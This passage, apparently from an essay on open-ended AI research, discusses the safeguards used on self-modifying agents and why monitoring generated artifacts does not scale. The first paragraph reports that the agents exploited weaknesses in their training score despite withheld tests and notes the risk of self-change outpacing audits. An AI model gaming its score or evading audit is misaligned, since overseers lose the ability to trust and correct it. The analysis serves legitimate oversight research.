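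Experiments with self-modifying agents already limit them in several ways. Zhang and colleagues ran their hyperagents in a sandbox, withheld the final test tasks from them, and logged every prompt, code change and failure. The agents still improved, so useful self-modification doesn't require unrestricted access. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a less restricted version for comparison, so the experiments can't show how much novelty the limits prevented. Withholding the final tests also didn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. Zhang and colleagues warn that such safeguards may work less well as systems grow more capable, because a system might change itself faster than people can audit it.

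Moser and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgment, but people are slow. An enhanced POET run could generate about 205,000 candidate courses in 12 days. At one minute each, a person working day and night would need 142 days to review them all. Sheth and colleagues suggest screening every artifact with automatic monitors that use little compute and flag only the worrying ones for people to review. For behaviour that no procedure can fully decide, such a monitor must either miss some harmful artifacts or flag some harmless ones. If it flagged one course in ten, the reviewer would still need 14 days, slightly longer than the run.
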